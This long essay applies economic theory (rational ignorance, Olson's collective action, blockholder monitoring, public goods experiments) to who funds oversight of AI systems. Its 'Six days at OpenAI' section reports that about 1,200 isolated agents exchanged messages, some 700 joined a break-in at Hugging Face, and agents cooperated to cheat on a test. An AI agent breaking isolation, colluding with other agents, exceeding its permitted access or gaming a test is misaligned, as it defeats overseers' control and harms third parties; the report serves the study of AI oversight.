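In *On Political Information and Culture*, Heese shows that Martinelli's conditions make a good outcome possible but do not guarantee it. If voters lean even slightly towards one option before they learn anything, there is also an equilibrium in which they learn little and that option wins whether or not it is better.

The votes of people who learn nothing can outweigh the small advantage of those who learn a little. Suppose A is the initial favourite but B is better. Of all voters, 95% learn a little and vote for B 52% of the time, while the other 5% learn nothing and vote for A. A then gets 45.6% of all votes from the first group and 5% from the second, so it wins with 50.6%. If only 3% voted for A without learning, A would get 49.6% and lose.

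Heese finds that voters sometimes learn more when others learn more, whereas in the usual account of free-riding people contribute less when others contribute more. If nearly everyone votes for the favourite by default, a single vote is very unlikely to matter, so each voter has little reason to learn. When others learn more, the race gets closer in the cases where the favourite is the worse option, which gives each voter more reason to learn. An electorate can therefore stay poorly informed because everyone correctly expects everyone else to know little.

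Heese interprets the two equilibria as different political cultures. Some people follow the news because they see it as a civic duty, while others assume that anything important will reach them through friends or social media. *Ethical Voters and Costly Information Acquisition* (Feddersen and Sandroni, 2006) similarly uses ethical motives to explain why voters make the effort to become informed. Norms of being informed are therefore a possible remedy, though Heese's model doesn't show how a society could move from one culture to the other.

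Simply giving people information has had disappointing results. In the first round of the Metaketa initiative, whose results Thad Dunning and colleagues published in 2019, researchers planned seven coordinated randomised trials in six countries. They gave voters information about politicians before an election and agreed in advance how to combine the results. They found no evidence that typical non-partisan campaigns changed how people voted. Heese suggests that such campaigns make it easier for individuals to learn but don't change what they expect of others. Voters may also have cared more about things the campaigns didn't cover.

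These trials seem to conflict with Ferraz and Finan's finding that published audits affected the re-election of Brazilian mayors. One difference is that local radio reported the results in the places where the audits had the most effect, so listeners knew that their neighbours had heard them too. This fits Heese's explanation, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the studies also covered different countries and kinds of information.

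### Not knowing what there is to learn

In Downs's account, voters know roughly what they would gain from learning about politics and decide against it. Critics such as Jeffrey Friedman doubt that most people make any such decision. Gibbons's *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical* describes their alternative, *radical ignorance*, in which people don't know what they are missing. According to Friedman, most people who don't register to vote give reasons other than the small effect of a single vote. Tom Hoffman, following Joseph Schumpeter, argues that people mostly attend to family, work and other things that concern them directly, and seldom think about politics.

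The distinction seems to matter for policy, because a reward for learning can't influence someone who doesn't know there is anything to learn. Gibbons argues that the two accounts are compatible, because people may respond to the low value of political information without consciously weighing it, much as they stop noticing an advertisement they have no use for. He also argues that the right incentives could overcome even radical ignorance, and that the complexity of the information matters more than which kind of ignorance people have. A prize might get people to learn the name of their representative, but would be much less likely to get them to understand monetary policy.

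Rational ignorance and radical ignorance both predict that people will know little, but they suggest different first steps toward a remedy. Making information easier to get or more valuable should help if the problem is rational ignorance. Under radical ignorance, somebody also has to tell people that a question exists.

### Shortcuts and complaints

Voters may not need to study institutions. They can use party labels, the opinions of people they trust or their own economic fortunes as shortcuts, and some political scientists argue that these let them vote almost as if they were well informed. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) summarises the evidence on both sides. Critics have found that shortcuts don't fully make up for missing information and sometimes lead to worse decisions. Gibbons adds that it also takes time to learn which shortcuts are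 reliable.

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that legislators use a different kind of shortcut to supervise government agencies. In *police-patrol* oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's activities for problems. In *fire-alarm* oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and it steps in when they do. They argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms because the people with the most at stake do most of the watching, and legislators spend their time on cases that somebody cares about.

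Fire-alarm oversight is a strong reply to Downs because it doesn't require most people to know anything. A family that loses its benefits has far more than half a cent at stake, and one successful complaint can fix a fault that affects thousands of others. But fire alarms work best when the harm is obvious to the victims and large enough to be worth a complaint. A thousand people who each lose $10 may never complain, although together they have lost $10,000. Organised groups can also complain more easily than scattered individuals, which can reproduce the advantage Downs expected producers to have.

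### When better information backfires

Contrary to what the argument has assumed so far, Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita show that better-informed voters can fail to get better government because politicians adjust their behaviour to what voters can see.

In one model, a politician is either a moderate, who does what voters want, or an extremist with other aims. After one term, voters choose between the incumbent and a challenger. If voters know only how well off they are, an extremist can slightly improve her chances of re-election by moderating slightly. If they see exactly what she did, any departure from their preferred policy reveals that she is an extremist. She must then either imitate a moderate completely or give up on re-election and do as she likes.

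Suppose that half of all politicians are extremists, that everyone gives the first term 80% of the weight and the second 20%, and that an extremist's preferred policy causes voters a loss of 1 in each term. When voters can see her policy, an extremist ignores their wishes and loses the election. When they can't, she moves about a fifth of the way towards what they want, which cuts their first-term loss to about 0.65. She also has a fair chance of re-election, since voters can't be sure whether she is an extremist. In this example, the expected loss, weighted over both terms, is 0.45 for informed voters and about 0.35 for uninformed ones.

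If the second term mattered more, an extremist facing informed voters would imitate a moderate. The voters would get good policy in the first term but couldn't tell that she was an extremist. Whether information helps overall therefore depends on how much politicians want re-election and how much voters care about the future. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita stress that they aren't claiming voters would be better off knowing less than they do now. Their result is a reason not to assume that every additional fact voters learn improves oversight.

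### When an AI system makes the decision

Suppose a city uses an AI system to choose which benefit claims to investigate, and the system wrongly singles out people with irregular working hours. To vote on this issue, a citizen has to find out that an AI system makes the choices, that it makes this mistake, and which candidates would correct it. Until she learns that an AI system makes the choices, she has no reason to look for the rest.

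This makes Martinelli's optimistic result less likely to apply. That result requires even a small effort to make a voter's judgement slightly more accurate, but an hour spent searching for an AI system that the city hasn't disclosed may yield nothing. If voters must put in this much effort before they learn anything, an expected gain of half a cent won't motivate them, however many voters there are. If most people assume that the system works, Heese's low-information equilibrium, in which "keep it" wins by default, is also a real possibility.

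The term "radical ignorance" better describes someone who doesn't know the system exists. A chatbot might explain the city's rules to her in a minute, but only if she thinks to ask. A notice on each decision letter or a public register of AI systems would address this problem more directly. Notices go to the people affected, who already have a private reason to look into their own cases. Registers are more useful to journalists and campaigners, and few other people are likely to read them.

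Complaints also work less well when victims can't see the fault. A claimant who gets an investigation letter, or an applicant wrongly refused a loan, may think she was unlucky. A legal aid charity that handles 500 investigation letters might notice that many recipients work irregular hours. Oversight that relies on complaints therefore depends on somebody paying to gather enough cases to reveal a pattern.

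Officials' choices also depend on what the city publishes. If voters learn only that the city uses AI, and many of them distrust AI, officials may abandon a system that makes fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaced. If the city also publishes how often the system and the clerks wrongly single people out, officials gain more from reducing errors than from avoiding AI. Voters could then judge the results without understanding how the system works, though they would still need someone to check that the city had counted the errors honestly.

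## Whether large stakeholders will pay for oversight that others use

Checking how often a city's AI system makes mistakes is worth little to any one voter but might be worth a lot to a company that insures hundreds of cities. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a group may get a collective good because one member has enough at stake to pay for it alone, and the smaller members then benefit for free.

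### One member with enough at stake

In Olson's account, a member who receives a fraction F of the group's total gain V has reason to provide a good that costs C if

F × V > C

For the $50,000 evaluation with $200,000 of benefits, this again means a share of more than a quarter. But a member with that share stops buying too early, like the benchmark producer in Esposito and Zhang's model, because it counts only its own fraction of the value of each additional unit.

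Suppose an insurer would bear 30% of the losses that the evaluations prevent. The first evaluation is worth $60,000 to the insurer, so it pays the $50,000 cost. The second is worth $80,000 to everyone together but only $24,000 to the insurer, so nobody buys it, even though it is worth more than it costs. Everyone else gets $140,000 of benefit from the first evaluation without paying. Olson described this as a tendency towards "exploitation" of the great by the small, but noted that no moral conclusion follows from the arithmetic. Unequal stakes help get oversight funded, just as it helped to have half of the beneficiaries in one country rather than spread evenly over ten.

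The shortfall grows with the number of people who benefit. If ten times as many people start using the AI system and the insurer covers none of the new users, the second evaluation becomes worth $800,000 to everyone combined but is still worth $24,000 to the insurer.

Olson called a group *privileged* if at least one member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone. A privileged group with several such members can still fail for a while if each waits for another to pay, though Olson doubted that they would all keep waiting. In a somewhat larger group, no member gains enough to pay alone, but a few would gain by sharing the cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these few have a free-rider problem of their own, and that they can't punish everyone else by withdrawing without hurting themselves. Olson thought such a group might succeed or fail, depending partly on whether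 its members notice when one of them stops paying.

### Shareholders who watch the managers

Companies are the best-studied case, since small shareholders have little reason to investigate the management themselves. Shleifer and Vishny (1986), in *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control*, modelled a large minority shareholder as a partial solution. She monitors the managers if

α × Δ > c

where α is her share of the company, Δ is the gain in its value and c is the cost of monitoring. A shareholder with 5% who expects a gain of $100 million will spend up to $5 million, though the shareholders together would benefit from spending anything up to $100 million. If five people held 1% each instead, none of them would spend more than $1 million.

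In *Blockholders*, a survey of this research, Edmans and Holderness (2017) let the cost of monitoring vary. If the cost is equally likely to be anything up to $20 million, monitoring is always worthwhile for the shareholders as a group, but the 5% holder monitors only a quarter of the time. They add that when the gain from monitoring grows with the size of the company, the dollar value of a stake matters more than the percentage. A bank that lends billions of dollars through an AI system could therefore have good reason to pay for an evaluation even if it accounts for only 1% of the system's use.

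Edmans and Holderness cite a finding that 96% of American listed companies have at least one shareholder with 5% or more. But the largest holders are often the managers. In a 1995 sample, company insiders with large holdings owned 26.8% on average, compared with 11.8% for outsiders, and 62% of the individuals with large holdings were both directors and officers. A manager who owns a quarter of a company gains a lot from good management but has little interest in an independent check on it.

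Share prices tend to rise when a new large shareholder arrives, according to the economist Richard Zeckhauser. The largest rises occur when investors think the newcomer wants control of the company, so those rises may not reflect the value of patient monitoring. Edmans and Holderness also warn that large shareholders choose which companies to buy into, and say they know of no credible way to separate the effect of ownership from the reasons for it.

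A large shareholder who finds a problem can sell her shares instead of fixing it. In Edmans and Holderness's model, the chance to sell before others find out gives her less reason to monitor, although the threat of a sale can discipline managers by putting the share price at risk. A hospital chain that suspects its diagnostic software of missing haemorrhages can similarly switch to another supplier. This protects its own patients, but other hospitals learn nothing unless the chain explains why it left.

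### Index funds with large holdings and little to gain

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, cast about 25% of the votes at S&P 500 companies, according to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management*. Lucian Bebchuk, who has written several critical studies of them, projected that their share could reach 40% by 2040. Under Shleifer and Vishny's rule, shareholders of this size should be excellent monitors.

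Bebchuk and Hirst argue in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) that the three largest index fund managers underinvest in overseeing the companies they hold. They found that the managers devote limited staff time to most of these companies and communicate privately with only a small minority. The managers look mainly for departures from general governance principles, give little attention to other problems that could matter to their investors, and tend to vote with management.

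Fund managers do so little monitoring partly because the money they invest belongs to their clients. If a fund holds 5% of a company and monitoring adds $100 million to the company's value, the clients gain $5 million. A manager that charges 0.1% a year collects an extra $5,000 a year in fees. Rival funds that track the same index get the same increase in returns, so the manager can't use the improvement to attract customers. Bebchuk, Cohen and Hirst (2017) conclude that activist hedge funds have much better incentives but don't solve the whole problem.

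Edmans and Holderness cite research by Appel, Gormley and Keim, who found that index funds do improve governance, which fits the funds' claim that they vote actively. Lund and Robertson (2023) object to grouping three distinct managers under the label "Big Three". Jack Bogle, who founded Vanguard, called index funds "the best hope for corporate governance". His view has some merit because a fund that has to hold every company in an index can't sell the badly run ones, so it has more reason to fix them.

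These findings are compatible because applying one voting policy to thousands of companies costs little and may well improve them, even if each company still gets far less close study than the clients would want. A large stake leads to spending on AI oversight only if the person who decides on the spending keeps enough of the gain. An insurer's executives might not, for example, if their bonuses depend on this year's premiums and the losses would come in ten years.

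### When public money replaces private gifts

If the largest contributors give too little, a government could tax them and spend the money on oversight. Peter Warr in 1983, and Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian in 1986, showed that this may leave total spending unchanged. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that the total raised depends on the contributors' combined income, not on how that income is divided among them.

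Take two donors with incomes of $90 million and $60 million. Each cares equally about their own spending and about the total oversight fund, G, and counts the other's gift as part of the resources available. Each therefore wants the fund to be half of their own income plus the other's gift. In millions of dollars, this means

2G = 90 + the poorer donor's gift

2G = 60 + the richer donor's gift

The two gifts add up to G, so adding the equations gives 4G = 150 + G, and G is $50 million. The richer donor gives $40 million and the poorer one $10 million. Under Samuelson's condition, the total would be $75 million.

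If the government takes $5 million from each donor and spends it on oversight, each donor treats the tax as a gift already made and gives $5 million less, so the fund stays at $50 million. Moving money between the donors has no effect either, because the size of the fund depends only on their combined income of $150 million.

This *neutrality result* holds only if the government raises the money from contributors, takes no more from each than they were giving, and donors care about the total rather than who provides it. If the government takes $20 million from each, the poorer donor can't cut a $10 million gift by $20 million, so the fund rises, but $40 million of public money adds only $5 million, bringing the total to $55 million. Raising $10 million from people who give nothing adds about $3.3 million, because the donors respond to the bigger fund by giving less.

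Governments raise most of their money from people who wouldn't have donated. James Andreoni showed in 1988 that only the richest person contributes when there are many potential contributors, so the strict version of neutrality should seldom apply to a general tax. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality also fails if contributors consider how their gifts affect prices. Barbieri and Malueg found that when contributors have private information, each public dollar can displace less than, exactly or more than a dollar of gifts. A government that starts to fund AI evaluators should therefore expect some donors to move their money elsewhere, but it can't tell from the theory how many will.

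### Who pays to check AI developers

Philanthropists provide much of the publicly disclosed funding for independent research on AI. Epoch AI is a non-profit that tracks trends in AI and runs the FrontierMath benchmark. Its *Funders* page lists five grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | FrontierMath | $70,000 |
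| April 2025 | General support | $8,500,000 |
| March 2026 | Public tracker of data centres | $2,740,000 |
| July 2026 | Computing | $600,000 |
| October 2026 | General support | $22,732,096 |

The grants total about $34.6 million, and everyone can use the research they support. This resembles Olson's privileged group, except that Coefficient Giving pays because it values benefits to other people, not because it receives a quarter of the benefit itself. The supply of this research therefore depends on how long Coefficient Giving ranks AI above its other causes.

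METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, has a broader funding base. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning developers let it run their models without charge.

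METR has also become stricter about individual donors. Elizabeth Barnes of METR once wrote that it was open to donations from employees of AI developers if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations from employees of frontier AI companies. This removes a conflict of interest, but it also excludes people who understand the risks well and can afford to give. Barnes described fundraising as limiting METR's recruiting to some degree, especially given what AI companies pay.

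Insurers and large customers have a financial reason to pay for oversight. An insurer that covers 500 hospitals using the same diagnostic model could save a lot of money by finding out where the model fails. But it would gain more by keeping the results to itself, since rival insurers could use published findings to set their own prices. An insurer might well pay for private checks, then, without making the results public. METR names no insurer among its supporters.

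### Six days at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI invited the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

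Two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. METR paid its staff from its own funds, and rival developers learned for free how agents can cooperate to cheat on a test. OpenAI, a large stakeholder, thus paid for a good that others use, as we would expect from Olson's argument.

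But the stakeholder also set the terms. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. The investigators answered seven agreed questions and did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. They admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls during drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

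Commenters on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* were divided. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because METR's access to future incidents and its free tokens depend on OpenAI's goodwill. Another complained that the investigators couldn't examine the agents' earlier break-ins to OpenAI's own systems or whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. A third pointed out that OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and invited the team back twice when the data wasn't enough.

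The complaint about scope seems the most serious. METR's candour about its constraints makes deliberate distortion less likely, but honest investigators limited to agreed questions may still miss the most important one. The terms can change from one engagement to the next. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide what non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR wrote in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had no formal access arrangements with developers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

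### What developers would choose to fund

Shleifer and Vishny's rule needs another term for developers, who also lose something when oversight exposes their faults. A developer pays for an evaluation if

α × Δ − d > c

where d is what it expects to lose from exposure, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. Suppose that a thorough evaluation costs $1 million and is worth $100 million to everyone, of which the developer gets 20%. If it expects to lose $30 million from exposure, it will refuse, even though its $20 million share is far more than the cost. A narrower evaluation might be worth only $20 million in total and expose the developer to a loss of $1 million. The developer would buy that one, since it comes out $2 million ahead, and could truthfully announce that it had paid for outside scrutiny.

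When a developer funds scrutiny of a rival, d is negative, because the developer may win customers that the rival loses. It might pay for an evaluation even if its share of the general benefit were close to zero. The public could learn a lot if every developer tested the others' products, but competitors can't see one another's logs, and they have reason to exaggerate what they find. They also gain little by exposing a fault that their own systems share, so faults common to the whole industry would attract the least private money.

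In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Olson's point about small groups helps explain Altman's response. There are so few leading developers that each one notices what the others do, and a company that accepts scrutiny loses less if its main rival accepts it too. Embedded evaluators could also notice problems that nobody had thought to ask about. But either company could withdraw its promise, and evaluators who depend on a company for access have the same reason for caution that METR described.

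Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force. If the companies choose and pay their own auditors, they will create the same conflict of interest that arises when bond issuers pay for their own credit ratings.

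In Olson's account of markets, a high price is a collective good for the firms in an industry, and the largest firm has the most reason to limit its output to protect that price, at its customers' expense. AI developers may similarly share an interest in public trust or in avoiding stricter laws, and an accord could serve that interest even if it involved little checking. There is no evidence that the signatories intended this. A good test of such an arrangement is whether the auditor can publish a finding that the company would rather hide. METR's August terms passed this test only in part, because OpenAI had the right to remove material.

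## What laboratory experiments show about voluntary contributions

The argument about large stakeholders assumes that people pay for a shared good only when their own gain covers the cost. Economists have tested this assumption for decades by giving people real money and letting them contribute some of it to something that benefits their whole group. Participants usually give more than a selfish person would but less than would be best for everyone. How long they keep giving depends on whether they can see what others do, talk to one another and penalise those who give little.

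### The linear public goods game

Most of these experiments use the *linear public goods game*. Each of n players receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common fund. Every token in the fund returns m tokens to each player, whoever put it there. The number m is called the *marginal per capita return*. Players face a free-rider problem when

m < 1 and n × m > 1

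Under the first condition a giver gets back less than she gave, and under the second the group gets back more.

With four players holding 20 tokens each and m = 0.4, a token in the fund returns 0.4 to the giver and 1.6 to the group.

| What the other three do | Earnings of a player who gives all 20 | Earnings of a player who keeps all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Give everything | 32 | 44 |
| Give nothing | 8 | 20 |

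In both rows, a player earns 12 more by keeping the tokens, so selfish players give nothing and earn 20 each, although they could have earned 32. Repeating the game doesn't change this prediction if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a selfish reason to give in that round, so giving in the round before can't earn a reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Early giving and its decline

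According to John Ledyard's *Public Goods: A Survey of Experimental Research* (1995), players in laboratory experiments typically start by giving about half of what would be best for the group, then give less as the rounds go on. Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies covering 711 groups. Groups contributed more when the marginal return on contributions was higher, when players could communicate and when the same players stayed together.

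In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked each player how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. Half were *conditional cooperators*, who give more when others give more, and a third were free riders. So players may not give less over time simply because they slowly work out that keeping everything earns them more.

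A mixture of the two types is enough to produce the decline. Suppose a group has one free rider and three conditional cooperators, each of whom gives what the other three gave on average in the previous round. If the cooperators start at 10 tokens, they give 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 1.3 in the sixth. Their contributions fall because the free rider lowers the average they match, not because they become more selfish.

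Voluntary commitments by AI developers could unravel in the same way, even if most of the developers were sincere. Conditional cooperation would also explain why Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer to embed outside evaluators, although commercial rivalry explains it just as well.

### Whether larger groups give less

Olson expected large groups to do worse than small ones at providing public goods. The number of players and the marginal return from contributing often change together, but *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) separated them. Larger groups did worse when the marginal return fell as the group grew, but the experiments did not support an effect of group size alone.

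Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested groups of up to 100 people. When each member received 0.3 units for every unit anyone contributed (m = 0.3), groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their endowments than groups of 4 and 10. When m was 0.75, group size made no significant difference.

A published evaluation of an AI system is non-rival, so m stays the same as the number of beneficiaries grows. These results therefore suggest that each person should give no less to an evaluation that helps a million people than to one that helps a thousand.

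The difficulty is that m is so small. A dollar spent on the $50,000 evaluation in the earlier example returns $4 to the whole group but only $0.0004 to the giver. The lowest m Isaac, Walker and Williams tried was about 0.04, a hundred times as high. In their groups of 100 with m at 0.3, each token returned 30 times its value to the group, and few public goods are that productive. People do give to charities that return them practically nothing, but for reasons these games weren't designed to measure.

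### Paying to punish free riders

Conditional cooperators in the basic game can respond to a free rider only by giving less, which also hurts the other cooperators. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let players pay to reduce a particular member's earnings. Players punished free riders heavily, even though punishing cost them money and brought them no material benefit. The further a free rider's contribution fell below the group's standard, the heavier the punishment. Punishment caused contributions to rise sharply.

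Higher contributions don't necessarily make the group richer. Suppose each token spent on punishment takes three from its target. In the four-player game, a free rider gains 12 tokens by keeping 20, so a punisher has to spend 5 tokens, removing 15, to make free-riding a loss. This leaves the group 20 tokens poorer. If the free rider gives everything from then on, the group earns an extra 12 tokens per round and needs two rounds to recover the 20, and a short game may end before then.

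Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton found in 2008 that in games of 10 rounds, groups that could punish free riders earned less than groups that couldn't, but in games of 50 rounds they earned more. Once everyone expected free riders to be punished, players seldom had to punish them.

People can also misuse the power to punish. In another 2008 experiment, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the same game with students in 16 cities. Players everywhere punished free riders, but in some places, such as Athens and Muscat, they also often punished people who had contributed more than the punishers themselves. This *antisocial punishment* was much rarer in Boston and Melbourne, and was more common where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weaker. Something similar could happen in AI without any ill will. A developer that reports more incidents than its rivals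 may get more bad press, which would discourage it from reporting the next one.

### When punishment helps

Experimenters have studied so many versions of the game that their results are hard to compare. Ledyard concluded in his survey that many factors "interact with each other in unknown ways". Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, addressed this by varying 14 features at once, including group size (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30), m (0.06 to 0.7) and whether players could chat. They tested 360 conditions on 7,100 people recruited online, and matched every game with punishment to an otherwise identical game without it.

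Punishment raised average giving from 73% of players' tokens to 80%. But it lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody gives and 1 is what it earns if everybody gives everything. In a second wave of games with a preregistered design, efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that could be due to chance.

The effect of punishment varied widely between settings. In the second wave, it raised efficiency from 0.63 to 0.81 in one setting and cut it from 0.72 to 0.40 in another. Whether players could chat was by far the best predictor of whether punishment helped or hurt. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects and coordinate its penalties, so that it neither over-punishes one free rider nor ignores another. How much a penalty cost the punisher and how much it took from the punished player made little difference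 to the predictions, though the researchers warn that their statistical model may have missed an effect.

In the 2025 experiment, longer games made punishment more effective only when players could chat. But Gächter, Renner and Sefton's groups did well over 50 rounds without talking. The 2025 experiment's longest games had only 30 rounds, so some groups may have needed more time to settle down.

If the same holds among AI developers, a forum where they agree on what counts as adequate scrutiny may do more than heavier penalties for those who fall short. But players in the game had little to discuss except how to earn more together, which benefited all of them. Developers could also use a forum to agree on less scrutiny, at the expense of people who have no part in it.

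### Who does the punishing

Punishing free riders is itself a public good, so it has its own free-rider problem, which economists call the *second-order free-rider problem*. Everyone in the group gains when a free rider reforms, but only the punisher pays. In the four-player example, each of the other members earns an extra 8 tokens per round once the free rider starts giving, whether or not they spent the 5 tokens that changed his behaviour, so each would rather someone else punished him. The same problem applies to a journalist who investigates a careless AI developer and to a customer who gives up a cheap product in protest.

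When one punisher is enough, and that person would gain more than the punishment costs them, the players face what the sociologist Andreas Diekmann in 1985 called the *volunteer's dilemma*. Each of n people gets a benefit v if at least one of them acts, and acting costs c, which is less than v. Each person would rather act than have nobody act, but would most like somebody else to do it.

If the n people are alike and can't coordinate, each settles on a probability q of doing nothing that makes acting and waiting equally attractive. Acting yields v − c for certain. Waiting yields v unless all of the other n − 1 people also do nothing, so

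v − c = v × (1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

which simplifies to qⁿ⁻¹ = c / v.

Suppose several companies notice the same dangerous fault in an AI tool they all use. Reporting it would cost the reporting company $1,000 in staff time, and each company would gain $10,000 if the fault were fixed.

| Companies that noticed | Chance that a given company reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
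| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

The fault is more likely to go unreported when more companies know about it, but the chance of this never rises above 10%. That limit is c / v, where c is what a company loses by reporting the fault and v is what each company gains if someone reports it. Making reporting easier lowers the limit, and the dilemma disappears if everyone knows whose job it is to report. These companies are identical, unlike the contributors in Varian's best-shot model, so none of them is the obvious volunteer.

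### Committees that may buy information

Contributing tokens is a rather abstract stand-in for oversight. Experiments resemble oversight more closely when a group has to reach a judgement and its members decide whether to gather information first, as in the theory of voting with costly information.

In *The curse of uninformed voting* (2013), Großer and Seebauer had 220 students in Cologne sit on committees of three or seven. Each committee chose by majority vote between two options, only one of which was correct, with equal odds for each. Before the vote, every member could pay 25 points for a private hint that was right three times out of four. If the committee chose correctly, every member received 200 points, whether or not they had bought a hint.

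The first hint raises the committee's chance of being right from 50% to 75%, which is worth 50 points to each member. A member therefore gains by buying it if nobody else does, so the members face a volunteer's dilemma. A second hint adds nothing, because it either agrees with the first or cancels it out. A third raises the chance to 84.4%, which is worth about 19 points to each member. No selfish member would pay 25 points for that, although it is worth 56 points to a committee of three.

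| Committee | Members who bought a hint | Correct decisions | Correct decisions if all had bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, free to abstain | 35% | 62.0% | 84.4% |
| Three, obliged to vote | 47% | 68.8% | 84.4% |
| Seven, free to abstain | 27% | 66.0% | 92.9% |
| Seven, obliged to vote | 38% | 69.0% | 92.9% |

If members were purely selfish and free to abstain, each would buy a hint about 32% of the time in a committee of three and about 13% of the time in a committee of seven. The students bought hints at the predicted rate in committees of three and at twice the predicted rate in committees of seven, where they free-rode less than purely selfish members would. Yet all four kinds of committee did worse on average than one informed member deciding alone, who would have been right 75% of the time. Members also bought fewer hints as the session went on.

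Uninformed members made committees less accurate by voting, because a random vote sometimes turns a narrow win for the better-informed side into a tie. When free to abstain, members without a hint still voted about 40% of the time. Had they all abstained, committees of seven would have been right about eight percentage points more often. Requiring everyone to vote led more members to buy hints, but it also forced those without one to guess. In the journal version, Großer and Seebauer (2016) likewise report poor performance in every treatment and call for a rethink of how juries and committees vote.

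*Ignorance and bias in collective decisions* (Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues, 2017) reports a related experiment in Mexico City, in which hints were right two times out of three and cost some members more than others. Members bought less information than theory predicts for selfish people, the reverse of most of the Cologne treatments. They too often voted without information, and those who did so most were the least likely to buy any. Elbittar and colleagues estimate that about 40% of members were biased, meaning they trusted a hunch when they had no evidence. Members also bought less information when changing the status quo required all votes cast to agree than when it required only a majority.

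A company board voting on an AI system could fail in this way. Each director can read the evaluation or assume the others have, and the minutes will show a full vote either way. The Cologne results suggest that the board would do better to give one director the time and duty to read it, and to make it acceptable for the others to abstain.

Mechtenberg and Tyran (2016) found that people collected more information than standard theory predicts, and were more motivated when they had asked to decide by voting than when the experimenters imposed a vote. *Voter motivation and the quality of democratic choice*, from the same project, reports that people collected less information when it cost more. Lowering the cost should therefore help, at least among people who want a say.

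### From the laboratory to a whole country

Players in most contribution games can see how much the group or each member gave. Oversight is much harder to observe, since outsiders can't easily tell how closely a company's reviewers looked. In Großer and Seebauer's *Information acquisition and revelation in committees* (2019), committees with fixed membership did even worse than committees whose members changed, although keeping the same players together helps in the contribution game. Großer and Seebauer attribute the poor results to limited feedback about members' efforts to get informed. Lasting relationships may therefore do little for oversight unless people can check one another's work.

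The game also resembles some parts of the oversight problem better than others. Millions of citizens can't talk as a group or penalise a neighbour who never reads about AI, whereas the few leading AI developers can watch, talk to and retaliate against one another. But these companies answer to investors, and the anger that leads a student to spend her own tokens on punishing a free rider may have little effect on how a company spends its money.

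In the standard game, the fund pays out after each round and everyone starts afresh, so a group that stops giving can recover fully in the next round. Lost reviewing skill takes time to rebuild, so if voluntary contributions to oversight decline as they do in the laboratory, the damage could last much longer.

Even experts find it hard to predict the results of one game from those of another. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict how efficient groups would be in 20 new games with punishment, given each game's rules and the result without punishment. The academics' average forecast was hardly better than guessing the same number every time. A statistical model trained on the earlier games explained about half of the variation and did better than all 553 people. A country differs from these games far more than they differ from one another, so we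 can't use the experiments to predict how much oversight its people would fund voluntarily.

Laboratory experiments are more useful for comparing specific rules. Suppose a regulator wants AI companies to support a shared evaluation fund and to penalise those that don't. It could collect a contribution by default and let companies withdraw it, or ask them to opt in. In the 2025 experiment, starting players' money in the fund made punishment more effective when they could withdraw any amount, but less effective when they had to leave all of it or none. The regulator could test both versions on a few hundred people before adopting either, but it would still have to find out whether companies respond as people do.

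## Contracts and matching schemes for funding public goods

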